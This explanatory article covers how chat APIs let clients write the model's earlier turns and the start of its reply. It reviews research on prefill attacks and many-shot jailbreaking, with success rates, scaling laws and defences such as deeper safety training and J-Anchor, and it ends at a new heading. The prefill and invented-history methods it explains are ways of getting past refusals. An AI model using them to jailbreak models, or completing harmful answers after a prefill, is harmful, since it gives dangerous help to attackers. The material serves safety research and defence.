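# Fabricated conversation histories and client control over message roles in model APIs

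## How a chat API turns messages into one text

A fabricated conversation history is a transcript of a conversation with a chat model in which someone other than the model wrote some of the model's lines. Software can send such a transcript to the model through an API, an interface for requests from other software, and the model then produces the next reply based on it. This is possible because, on most chat APIs, the program sends the whole conversation with every request, including the model's earlier replies. On a chat website, a person types one message at a time and the company stores the rest of the conversation.

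The provider is the company that runs the model and its API. The API customer is whoever holds the key that authorises requests, usually a business or a developer building a product, and the client is the software that sends those requests. Because the customer controls the client, the customer also controls what the transcript contains. This is mostly harmless. Providers teach customers in their own manuals to write lines for the model, which is the simplest way to do several ordinary jobs. But an attacker can use the same control to fabricate a transcript in which the model has already agreed to something it should refuse.

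### From one block of text to labelled messages

When OpenAI opened its API to a first group of customers in June 2020, the interface had no conversation format. OpenAI (2020) described it as "text in, text out". The customer sent a block of text, the prompt, and a GPT-3 model returned a continuation in the same pattern. Customers "programmed" the model by example. To get translations, a customer could write a few English sentences, each with its French counterpart, then one more English sentence, and the most likely continuation was the missing French. Invented samples of good output were therefore normal from the start, and nobody could mistake them for the model's own work because the customer had written the entire prompt.

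The underlying mechanism is still the same. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A customer who wanted a chatbot in those years had to write something like a play script, with a name before each speech, and stop the model before it wrote the human's next line.

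OpenAI moved to labelled messages on 1 March 2023, when it began selling access to GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT (Fortune, 2023). In the new interface, Chat Completions, the customer sent a list of messages, each with a role indicating whose words it held. "System" marked the customer's standing instructions, "user" the person asking and "assistant" the model. Coffey and Mital (2025) recall in *Why we built the Responses API*, OpenAI's account of its interfaces' development, that the company built Chat Completions in a single weekend and meant the roles as scaffolding for chat products.

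OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* explained that the model still received its input as a sequence of tokens, in a new format called Chat Markup Language (ChatML). The roles reached the model in that same sequence. In ChatML, each message consists of a special opening marker, the role, a line break, the text, and a closing marker.

OpenAI hoped that these labels would also help with security. A GitHub user, edwardzjl (2023), preserved a copy of the company's description of the format in *openai's chat markup language*. In it, OpenAI wrote that ChatML makes the source of each piece of text explicit to the model, and that this offered a chance to "mitigate and eventually solve injections". An injection is an instruction hidden in text that the model should only process, such as a sentence in an email telling the model to drop its task and do something else. A model that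 can tell the developer's instructions from the user's words, and both from its own, has at least some basis for ignoring a hidden instruction.

In the same document, OpenAI called it unsafe to write the whole labelled sequence by hand as an ordinary string, because a user who typed the markers into a text box could end their own message and begin another under a different role. It compared the flaw to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. With a list of messages, the provider's software can avoid this problem by treating everything inside a message as plain text and adding the real markers itself. Microsoft, which offered the model through its Azure cloud service, did let customers write the raw string for a time. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)* advised them to keep end users from entering the markers and to check that each prompt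 was well formed.

These precautions apply to the end user, who supplies the text inside one message, but not to the API customer, who writes the list of messages and labels each one. OpenAI's 2024 rulebook for its models, the Model Spec, states that the application always sets a message's role and the model never generates it, according to the copy that the Chinese cloud company DaoCloud hosts as DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec*. OpenAI later trained its models to rank the roles, but the ranking still relies on the labels the customer supplies.

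Anthropic, which provides the Claude models, kept the play-script format for longer. Its first format was a single string in which the word "Human" or "Assistant", preceded by two line breaks and followed by a colon, marked the start of each turn. According to Anthropic, its software rejected a prompt that did not begin with a human turn, did not end with an opening for the assistant, or ran to about 100,000 tokens or more, and it silently removed stray spaces. It did not check whether Claude had written the text under "Assistant". In November 2023, Anthropic's instructions for adding a system prompt to this format were to put text before the first human turn. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) saw "pretty serious prompt injection red flags" in a method that relied on joining strings together, but he credited Anthropic with honesty because OpenAI's tidier lists also ended up as a single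 stream of tokens.

Anthropic's replacement, the Messages API, takes a list much like OpenAI's, with the roles "user" and "assistant" and a separate field for the system prompt. Anthropic's migration guide shows a short conversation about glycolysis first as a string and then as a list, in nearly the same words. The API then converts the list into what Anthropic's reference manual calls "a format suitable for the model".

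A chat template is the rule that performs this transformation. Templates are easiest to study on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models, gives two examples in *Chat templates*. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were trained from the same base model, but Mistral's template marks the start and end of each user message, while Zephyr's puts a marker with the speaker's role before every message. A model's answers get drastically worse if the markers differ from the ones used in its chat training. Templates usually end with the marker that opens an assistant message, because without it the model may continue the user's message instead of answering. ChatML spread well beyond OpenAI, and PyTorch's *ChatMLTemplate* describes it as the default template for Hugging Face models.

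### The same request, written twice

OpenAI's current developer guide, *Conversation state*, includes an example request that presents a knock-knock joke as a list with three entries. The first has the role "user" and the content "knock knock." The second has the role "assistant" and the content "Who's there?" The third has the role "user" and the content "Orange."

A template like ChatML turns the messages into one unbroken sequence. Each message becomes an opening marker, the role name, a line break, the message text and a closing marker. If the user writes "knock knock.", the assistant replies "Who's there?" and the user answers "Orange.", the sequence contains those three messages in that format, followed by an opening marker and the word "assistant", where the next reply begins. The model receives this sequence as numbers, called tokens. Microsoft's guide gives a smaller example, a single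 user message reading "Hello" followed by the opening of a reply, which becomes seven tokens: 100264 (opening marker), 882 ("user"), 198 (line break), 9906 ("Hello"), 100265 (closing marker), 100264 (opening marker) and 78191 ("assistant").

Suppose the client sent "knock knock.", the model answered "Who's there?", and the client stored that answer, added "Orange." and sent all three messages back. Now suppose instead that the client never made the first request, and a programmer typed "Who's there?" into the second entry by hand, as in OpenAI's guide under the heading "Manually construct a past conversation". The roles and words are the same in both cases, so the template produces the same sequence of numbers.

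Let *m* be the list of messages and *T* the chat template, so that *T*(*m*) is the token sequence. The model computes the probability of each possible next token given that sequence, *p*(next token | *T*(*m*)). The template's inputs include the role and content of each message, but not who wrote the content. If two lists *m* and *m′* have the same roles and contents in the same order, then *T*(*m*) = *T*(*m′*), and the probabilities for the reply are equal. The replies can still differ from run to run because the software usually picks tokens with some randomness, but this is also true of two requests with genuine histories.

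A genuine reply sent back as a plain text message keeps no trace of its origin. The server turned the model's output into text before returning it, and when the client sends that text back, the server converts it into tokens again, just as it would convert typed words. A plain message in these request formats has a role and some content, but no field for proof of authorship, though a provider could in principle have its server recognise the model's earlier output and flag it for the model. On an open-weight model, anyone can check this by running both lists through the template and comparing the results.

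So the label "assistant" records where somebody put a piece of text, not who wrote it. The argument covers only the case in which the typed words match what the model would have said. An invented line in a different style, or one that agrees to something the model would have refused, gives a different sequence, and experiments are needed to show whether a model can detect the difference. The argument does rule out any check that relies on the label alone.

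### Why the client resends the history

A stateless API keeps no conversation between requests. OpenAI still calls each text generation request "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes its interface as stateless by default, so the client sends the full history every time. The same document explicitly allows customers to invent assistant messages: "Earlier assistant messages don't have to come from Claude."

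The University of Cambridge course page *Keeping track of information* states that calls to a language model are inherently stateless and that the caller has to carry forward whatever should last. The model therefore needs the earlier conversation, or a processed form of it, for each reply. This is true even when the provider stores the transcript on its own servers, an option that OpenAI and Anthropic both now offer.

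Coffey and Mital's account doesn't explain why providers left clients to store and resend the conversation, so the reasons are partly guesswork. Habit and scale were probably both factors. The completion interface of 2020 already worked this way. By default, OpenAI also ran requests on machines shared among customers, and any free machine can handle a request that contains the whole conversation. If the provider stored the conversation, each machine would have to fetch it first, and the provider would have to protect it and eventually delete it.

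Resending also makes long conversations more expensive for the customer. Anthropic bills by the token because tokens "represent the underlying cost to our systems", and the same early messages are billed again on every turn. If each exchange adds *k* tokens, the *n*th request and its reply come to about *nk* tokens, and all *n* together to *kn*(*n* + 1)/2. Twenty exchanges of 200 tokens make a conversation of 4,000 tokens, which would just fit into the 4,096 that GPT-3.5 Turbo could handle at its launch, but the customer pays for 42,000. At the launch price of $0.002 per thousand, that is about eight cents instead of one, a small difference for one chat but a larger one across a million. Providers have since reduced this expense with caching, which still leaves the client in control of what the transcript says. The server briefly keeps its processed version of a repeated opening, and the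 provider charges less for reusing it. Willison noted that this particularly suits ongoing conversations, because each new prompt includes a full copy of the transcript.

In return, customers get control over the model's input. They can drop passages that have become irrelevant, correct wrong ones, and move the conversation elsewhere without asking the provider. But unless the provider keeps records and compares them with what customers send, it has no more evidence than the model does that an assistant message is genuine.

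### Ordinary reasons to write the model's lines

The oldest use is the worked example, carried over from the completion era. In Microsoft's ChatML guide, the customer builds a tax assistant by placing two invented questions and answers before the real user's question. One answer gives 18 April as the 2023 filing deadline and links to the tax authority's site. The model picks up both the facts and the manner of the answers. Microsoft put these answers in ordinary assistant messages and repeats the advice for the later list format. OpenAI had at first recommended a more transparent method. In edwardzjl's copy of the ChatML description, examples belong in system messages with the names "example_user" and "example_assistant", which kept them visibly separate from anything the model had really said. In an ordinary assistant message, a sample answer has the same form as a real one.

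A more ordinary case is restoring a session. When a person closes an app on Monday and reopens it on Thursday, the client loads the saved messages from its own database and sends them with the new question. These messages may all be genuine, but the provider receives them in the same form as invented ones. If the app's owner has corrected an error in the saved copy, the request doesn't show the change.

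Clients have to edit the history of a long conversation before sending it. Google's *Manage application history* gives three reasons for not sending everything: models accept only so much input, long histories cost more, and they can dilute the model's focus on the latest question. It describes two remedies. A sliding window keeps only the last few turns, such as the last five questions and answers, but may lose something important from earlier. Summarisation has a model condense the older part from time to time. The documentation of Opper, a company that sells access to models, suggests putting such a summary into a single assistant message. The history then contains an assistant turn that never occurred in the conversation, even if a model wrote every word of it, though the purpose is honest.

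When a customer switches models partway through a conversation, the new model receives earlier replies labelled "assistant", none of which it wrote. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers models from several companies, and its *Anthropic Claude Messages API* recommends an interface with one set of parameters for every model there that accepts messages. A customer can start a conversation with one company's model and hand it to another's when the first is down, too expensive or not good enough for the next step. A provider that rejected every assistant message its own model had not produced would block this use, along with hand-written examples and many summaries.

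Researchers and engineers also write histories for testing. When they test how models behave at the tenth turn of a conversation, it helps to hold the first nine constant, and the easiest way to do that is to write those turns once and send the same text to every model. Evaluation software also handles the labels directly. According to its manual, lm-evaluation-harness, a tool for running models through standard tests, can apply each model's chat template to the test questions and add a few words, such as "The answer is:", after the marker that opens the assistant's reply, so that the model only has to finish the sentence.

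## Writing the start of the model's reply

A prefill is text that the client writes at the start of the model's next reply, such as the few words that lm-evaluation-harness can place after the assistant's opening marker. Unlike an invented earlier turn, which is a complete message, a prefill is the beginning of a message that the model continues.

Anthropic promoted the technique to its customers in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a guide from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The client adds a last message with the role "assistant" and begins the answer there. In one example, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour, the developer writes that Claude has none but would pick green if it had to, and Claude supplies only the reason. Most uses are more routine. A program that expects JSON, a format for structured data, may fail if the reply opens with a friendly sentence,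 so the developer writes the opening brace and Claude continues with the data. In role-play, starting the reply with a character's name in square brackets helps Claude stay in character through a long conversation.

Letting the client write the start of the reply requires only a small change to the chat template. The template places the client's words after the marker that opens the assistant's message and omits the closing marker, so the model continues from those words. As with earlier turns, nothing marks the words as the client's, though a model may detect an opening that is unlike its own writing.

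### Why a prefill weakens refusals

A model writes a reply one token at a time, so by the chain rule of probability the chance of a whole reply is a product. For a request *x* and a reply made of the tokens *y*₁ to *yₙ*,

*P*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × *p*(*yₙ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₙ*₋₁).

A prefill of *k* tokens removes the first *k* factors from the product. The client has chosen those tokens, so how unlikely the model was to generate them no longer matters. The model generates from token *k* + 1 onward, conditioned on the earlier ones.

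This is harmless for an opening brace, but for a dangerous request the risk depends on which of the multiplied probabilities safety training has made small. The figures in this table are invented. "Opening" is the probability that the model begins by agreeing, and "continuation" is the probability that it then gives the harmful answer.

| Invented model | Opening | Continuation | Harmful answer, no prefill | Harmful answer, opening prefilled |
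|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, trained mainly on the opening | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.9 |
| B, trained harder on the opening | 0.00001 | 0.9 | 0.000009 | 0.9 |
| C, trained on the continuation too | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.00003 | 0.03 |

In a test that only sends each model the request, B looks a hundred times safer than A and also safer than C. With a prefill, B is exactly as weak as A, and C is thirty times safer than either. Ordinary safety tests can therefore rank models in the wrong order for resistance to prefills.

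In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) describe the extreme case of what they call shallow safety training. Training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at one. The full answer then has zero probability, but the model will still complete it for anyone who supplies the first token.

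### What researchers found in 2023 and 2024

In *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) tested prefills on four open-weight chat models, two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and two of Vicuna. For each of 485 harmful requests from an existing collection, a helper model without safety training wrote an opening that signalled compliance but did not contain the requested information. This took about a second per request, whereas earlier attacks, which used automated searches to find an effective prompt, could take an hour or two.

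According to Llama Guard, an automatic classifier, the smaller Llama 2 answered none of the requests without a prefill and 66% with one. One of the researchers also read the replies and put the second figure at 91%. Llama Guard's count was lower because the classifier tended to mark harmful text as safe if it contained an apology. With a prefill, the larger Llama 2 answered 51% and both Vicuna models about 86%, again by the classifier's count. The answers were often worse than these compliance rates suggest. Some were very general, and some were possibly wrong.

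Vega and colleagues also explain where the attack is possible. Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls its whole input, including the start of the reply. An API that doesn't let customers write the start of the reply is protected from the attack, whichever model it serves.

Anthropic's API let clients write the start of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) combined a prefill with a specially written prompt and tested 50 harmful requests on Claude models from 2.0 to 3.5 Sonnet. With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack had a 100% success rate on every model. That figure allows for repeated attempts, up to 10 per request for Claude 2.0 and up to 100 for Claude 2.1, where the judge also counted some harmless replies as harmful. Because the prompt also contributed,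 the result doesn't show how much of the success came from the prefill. They treated prefilling as a weakness created by the API's design.

Qi and colleagues investigated why prefills work. On 330 harmful requests, the smaller Llama 2 chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. They then reversed the attack by prefilling refusals into base models, which have had no safety training. The base version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests without a prefill, and to between 2.1% and 16.4% when its reply began with a refusal, depending on the wording. Google's Gemma 7B fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Base models have already learned from ordinary writing that text that begins with a refusal usually goes on refusing, so safety training can get most of its visible effect by changing just the first few tokens.

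Safety training seems to change mainly the first few tokens of a model's reply. Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer to each request and compared the safety-trained model's predictions with those of its base version at every token. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become less alike. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, it was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Well into a harmful answer, the two versions predicted nearly the same next words.

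They attribute this to the training data. People who write sample answers refuse dangerous requests at once, never partway through an answer. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on replies it writes itself. Once nearly all of its replies to dangerous requests open with a refusal, there are almost no harmful openings for the training to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* points to next-token prediction as a further cause, because models tend to continue a reply in the direction it has already taken, which concentrates the effect of safety training on the early tokens.

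Qi and colleagues' proposed fix was to train the model on the missing examples. They wrote 256, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. The training text contained the request, then the first *k* tokens of the harmful answer, then the refusal. Half the time *k* was zero, and otherwise it was between 1 and 100. Normal training data lacks such text because it is incoherent: a sentence about gathering materials breaks off and an apology begins. They also included harmless requests with the model's original answers to keep its other behaviour unchanged. The table shows the share of prefilled requests that the Llama 2 chat model answered harmfully.

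| Tokens prefilled | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

Before the fix, the first five prefilled tokens caused most of the damage, which is consistent with the shallow account. The fix reduced general helpfulness slightly, with the Llama model's win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%. But these results cover only one small model, and no prefill tested was longer than those in the training examples.

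### Open-weight models in 2026

A provider can refuse requests that contain a prefill, and Anthropic has removed the option from its newer models. Nobody can block prefills for an open-weight model running on someone else's computer. Input and output filters don't help either, because whoever runs the model can switch them off.

The largest study of such models is *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), from FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. The researchers tested 50 models from six developers on 179 requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They tried each request 115 times, using five versions of each of 23 kinds of prefill. Two automatic judges rated the replies without seeing the prefills, and an attempt counted as a success only if both judged that the reply gave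 strong help with the harmful request.

With that many attempts, even a model that usually refuses may give a harmful answer once, and the judges may make a mistake, so the study also put each request to the models 115 times without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1, for example, still gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests at least once, while Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused far more consistently. Prefills removed most of that difference. When an attacker could try all 115 prefills, the success rate was close to 100% for nearly every model. The lowest rate among the main recent models was 75%, for Qwen3-Next Thinking. With five tries using only the most effective kind of prefill, the rate was 74% for GLM-4.7 and over 90% for several others.

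Larger models were about as vulnerable as smaller ones in the same family, and in one Qwen3 family they were more vulnerable. The content of the prefill mattered more than model size. Across six recent models, a generic phrase of agreement succeeded on 20% of requests on average, while the most effective kind of prefill succeeded on 74%. A model that resists a generic phrase may therefore still be highly vulnerable to other prefills, and tests that use only such a phrase will underestimate the problem.

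For reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before the final answer, Struppek and colleagues put the prefill at the start of the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, the Qwen3 models, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking often wrote the harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. The researchers counted this as a success for the attacker, which seems right, because whoever runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B was much more resistant, and the attack succeeded on only 25% of requests. It usually wrote in its reasoning that the request was not allowed, and then refused.

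When the prefill left the reasoning stage empty and began the final answer directly, success against both GPT-OSS models rose to at least 99%. This fits the chain-rule account. GPT-OSS appears to decide whether to refuse while it reasons, so a prefill that comes before that decision often fails, while one that skips it nearly always works. Skipping the reasoning also lowered the model's score on a set of mathematics problems, normally 96.2%, by 10 to 54 points with nearly all the prefills. The attack is still a concern, because many harmful requests depend more on facts than on reasoning. A prefill written specially for GPT-OSS succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered the mathematics score by only 4.8 points.

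The study has limits that could make its numbers too high or too low. Automatic judges made all the ratings, and a manual check found a few errors in both directions. Nobody verified that the harmful answers were correct, which matters because some answers in the 2023 tests were quite poor. The requests were also fairly general, and harder technical ones might give different results.

Newer models are still vulnerable. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) tested Google's small Gemma 4 model, which gave harmful answers to at most 5% of requests when asked directly. Starting every reply with the same text raised that to between 80% and 89%, depending on the test set.

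### Attempts at a defence

Several groups have followed Qi and colleagues in trying to extend refusal further into the reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduces a staged order for the training examples. Staged training suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly overall as the standard version of the same training, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens. It also made the model more resistant to prefills.

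In June, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) introduced a more direct method in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, training models to react to a request the same way with and without a prefill. They first recorded the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply without a prefill, which strongly favour a refusal when the request is harmful. They then trained the model to give similar probabilities at every position along the prefill. In effect, the model learns to refuse a harmful request at any point in the prefill, as if it were just starting its reply.

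They measured this by how much a prefill raised the rate of harmful answers. Before training, the increase was 52 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 36 for Gemma 3 27B. After training, it was zero for both models on 50 pairs of requests and prefills that the training had not included. The Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 0.594 to 0.586.

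The group also tried three methods that compare a model's internal states instead of its output. None of them worked on its own, and one even raised Gemma's figure from 36 to 80 points. They failed because each token in these models can draw only on the tokens before it, and the request comes before the prefill. The internal states over the request are therefore identical whether or not a prefill follows, so a method that compares them has no difference to correct.

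The zeros deserve some caution, partly because they come from only fifty test cases. Even with no failures, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%. The score is also a difference between two rates, so it doesn't count requests that the model would have answered anyway. Gautam and colleagues tested only two models, using training that adjusts a small set of added weights.

Other defences leave the model's weights unchanged and intervene while it writes. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes one in which the software inserts the assistant's opening role marker again in the middle of a reply. The model's internal state at that marker separates harmful text from harmless text far more clearly than its state at the last word it wrote. The software can repeat this check as the reply grows and stop the reply if it detects harmful text.

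Yang and colleagues studied how a prefill affects a model's internal states by translating those states into words from the vocabulary. They tracked one signal for refusal and one for harmfulness, both measured in standard deviations above the average for harmless requests. In 383 successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, the refusal signal fell from 1.57 to 0.72 during the prefill and averaged 0.23 in the text that followed. The harmfulness signal fell much less, from 1.55 to 1.30, so the model still represented the content as harmful while its tendency to refuse faded.

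J-Anchor, a defence built on this finding, measures both signals just before the prefill begins. If either is strong enough, J-Anchor raises the refusal signal whenever it drops too far, during the prefill and afterwards. Across three models, this cut the success rate of a single fixed opening from between 54% and 89% of requests to at most 3.8%. Prefills of 500 tokens succeeded at most 2.5% of the time. J-Anchor worked less well on a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, where the corresponding rates reached 5.0% and 11.5%.

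The defence also caused some extra refusals of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. Gemma 4 refused 16% of these in one test, up from 12%, and Qwen3.5-4B refused 17% in another, up from about 12%. Such figures depend heavily on the judge. For one version of the repeated-marker defence on Gemma 4, one automatic judge counted 68% of harmless requests as refused and another counted 9%. J-Anchor can also fail to switch on. In a test that combined a gradual, many-turn attack with long prefills, it stayed off in 16 of 100 conversations. Of those 16, 13 ended in a harmful answer, compared with one of the 84 in which it switched on. All four models were small, and the two from the Qwen family ran without their reasoning stage.

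*Inference-Time Vulnerability Beyond Shallow Safety* reports that a few tokens inserted at any point in a reply can change a model's later behaviour, and that the strength of a model's internal refusal signal doesn't predict how well it withstands this. These findings are in some tension with J-Anchor's results, which suggest that restoring the signal helps against prefills. Even if restoring it helps, a strong signal may not be a reliable sign that a model is safe.

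For open-weight models, the bigger difficulty is that J-Anchor and the repeated-marker check work only if the person running the model turns them on. A company that hosts a model for customers could do so, but someone who wants harmful answers from their own copy will not. The developer therefore has to train the protection into the weights before release.

Yang and colleagues also tested two trained defences. When they applied the 2024 fix to Llama 3.1 8B, at most 1% of attacks with a short fixed opening succeeded, but 56% to 66% of attacks with 500-token prefills did. This is probably because the original training examples never went past 100 tokens, so the model learned to recover only early in a reply. Circuit Breakers, another method from 2024, trains a model to disrupt its own internal states when they lead towards harmful output. On the same model, it kept the success rate of long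 prefill attacks to 3.2% or less. So training can make a model resist even long prefills, at least at this size.

But someone who has the weights can retrain them. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the ordinary Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, and after six small updates the share of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. Their version with deeper safety training was still vulnerable to this. Prateek Mittal, a co-author, said in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deep safety training is necessary for stronger defences but will not be enough by itself. Others have published methods for removing refusals. Struppek and colleagues tested altered copies of three recent models, which answered between 78% and 98% of the harmful requests without any prefill. Better training takes away the easiest attack, which needs only a sentence or two of text,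 but an attacker can still alter the model or find a copy that someone else has altered.

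## Filling the history with hundreds of invented exchanges

Besides prefilling the start of the model's reply, a client that controls the whole transcript can add invented earlier exchanges in which the assistant answers every request, including dangerous ones. After enough of these exchanges, the model tends to answer the next request in the same way.

The cause is in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. GPT-3 was the first model to show this clearly, and OpenAI's early customers relied on it to get translations by writing a few sentence pairs. More examples often help. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) gave models hundreds or thousands of examples and saw significant gains on a wide variety of tasks. They also found that this many examples can work about as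 well as fine-tuning and can override biases from a model's original training, which a handful of examples can't do. Refusal also comes from training, so enough examples might override it too.

The number of examples depends on the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. According to Anthropic's research summary *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), windows held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, and some held 1,000,000 or more by April 2024.

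### The 2024 study

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), a large group from Anthropic and elsewhere, used a model without safety training to write harmful answers to hundreds of questions. They shuffled the question-and-answer pairs, arranged them as a dialogue between a user and the assistant, and put the real request at the end. Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0, with up to 256 exchanges.

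The main set of requests covered four categories of harm. An automatic classifier marked each reply as harmful or not, matching human labels about 98% of the time. The table shows the share of Claude 2.0's replies that were harmful.

| Invented exchanges | Violence and hate | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
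| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

The rates were still rising at 205 exchanges, which took up nearly 70,000 tokens. At about 340 tokens per exchange, a 4,000-token window would have held only about a dozen, too few to have much effect on these requests. A million-token window has room for nearly 3,000 exchanges.

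Other behaviour changed after fewer exchanges. When the invented assistant insulted the user in reply to ordinary questions, Claude 2.0 did the same more than half the time after about eight exchanges, and more than 90% of the time after 256. The group also asked yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy. After about 128 exchanges, Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all gave the malign answer nearly every time. These answers are of little use to an attacker, but they show that the effect isn't specific to one company's model.

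An attacker may have no examples of the answer they want, so Anil and colleagues placed requests about deception after exchanges on other topics. Exchanges about discrimination alone failed, but a mixture from every category except deception worked about as well as exchanges about deception. For requests in most other categories, a similar mixture was less effective than matching exchanges, though it improved as the number of exchanges grew.

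A separate part of the team wrote its own code and repeated the attack on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Given 128 invented exchanges, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of the 200 requests. The most successful attack that HarmBench's creators had previously tried on the model had a success rate of 2%.

### The scaling law

Success rates are a crude measure when an attack rarely works, because 0% could mean one chance in a thousand or one in a billion. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to particular harmful answers. They found that it followed a simple formula:

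−*E*[log *P*(harmful answer | *n* exchanges)] = *Cn*⁻ᵅ + *K*.

Here *n* is the number of invented exchanges, *P* is the probability of the harmful answer after them, and *E* is the average over many requests. The left side, called the negative log-likelihood, is zero if the model is certain to give the harmful answer and grows as that answer becomes less likely. *C* sets the curve's starting height, α determines how fast it falls as exchanges are added, and *K* is the lower limit it approaches. If *K* is zero, the curve is a straight line with slope −α when both axes are logarithmic.

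The paper doesn't print its fitted values, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question, *K* is zero, *C* is 8 and α is 0.5. With one exchange, the negative log-likelihood is 8, and the probability of the harmful answer is *e*⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. With 64 exchanges, the negative log-likelihood is 8 ÷ √64 = 1, and the probability is *e*⁻¹, or about 37%. The other columns show the same model after two kinds of safety training, one that doubles *C* and one that lowers α to 0.1.

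| Exchanges | Original model | *C* doubled | α lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 1.0% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 1.8% |

Doubling *C* makes the model look about 3,000 times safer in a test with a single exchange, but an attacker needs only four times as many exchanges to get back to the original probability. Lowering α doesn't change the result of the single-exchange test, but an attacker would need over a trillion exchanges to reach 61%.

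### Why training moved the start more than the slope

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve through Anthropic's supervised fine-tuning on sample answers and through reinforcement learning. Both raised the starting point, but neither made the curve less steep. The group then trained a model on the attack itself, using prompts with up to ten invented exchanges followed by a harmless answer. In tests with up to thirty exchanges, the starting point had moved again but the slope had barely changed. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts, with a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family, had the same result.

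A likely reason is that safety training mostly changes what a model does by default, while the slope reflects how quickly it learns from examples. That ability is useful, so developers have no reason to weaken it in ordinary training. The group found a similar power law on six harmless question sets, including trivia and logic, which suggests that the attack and ordinary in-context learning share a mechanism. If they do, it may be hard to reduce how much the attack gains from added examples without also weakening the model's ability to learn from harmless ones.

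The paper also includes a simplified mathematical model in which one part of the network averages the information from all the examples. As *n* grows, random differences between examples cancel out, and the expected success rate approaches its limit with a gap proportional to 1/*n*. In this model, the power law comes from the averaging, whatever the examples contain. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because it would give every language model the same exponent, whereas larger Claude models had steeper curves than smaller ones.

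Raising the starting value, *C*, may be enough while context windows are short, but it helps less as they grow. Going from 4,000 to 1,000,000 tokens makes room for 250 times as many exchanges. In the example above, with α at 0.5, *C* would have to rise almost sixteenfold to keep a full window as safe as before. Providers could cap the length of prompts, but this would also prevent honest customers from submitting long documents.

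Later work is more encouraging about training. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and some containing the attack followed by a proper reply. On three of four test sets, the trained model's curve no longer fell. With the longest prompts, usually 48 exchanges, the model gave acceptable answers to between 54% and 79% of harmful requests before training and at least 96% after. The trained model could still learn a harmless number task from examples, though automatic judges preferred the original model's replies in everyday conversations.

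Ackerman and Panickssery credit training examples that replaced the usual role markers with unfamiliar labels. Length may also have mattered, because their training prompts contained up to 65 exchanges, compared with ten in the 2024 study. Training against prefills similarly worked well only up to about the lengths it had covered.

On the fourth test set the curve still fell, and they projected that the model would start to fail at about 256 exchanges, or 32,000 tokens. They put the model's context window at 8,192 tokens, so they considered this four times what it could accept. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, ran Llama 3.1 with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. An attacker could therefore reach the projected failure point, and nobody has shown that the training still works at that length.

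### Changing the prompt before the model reads it

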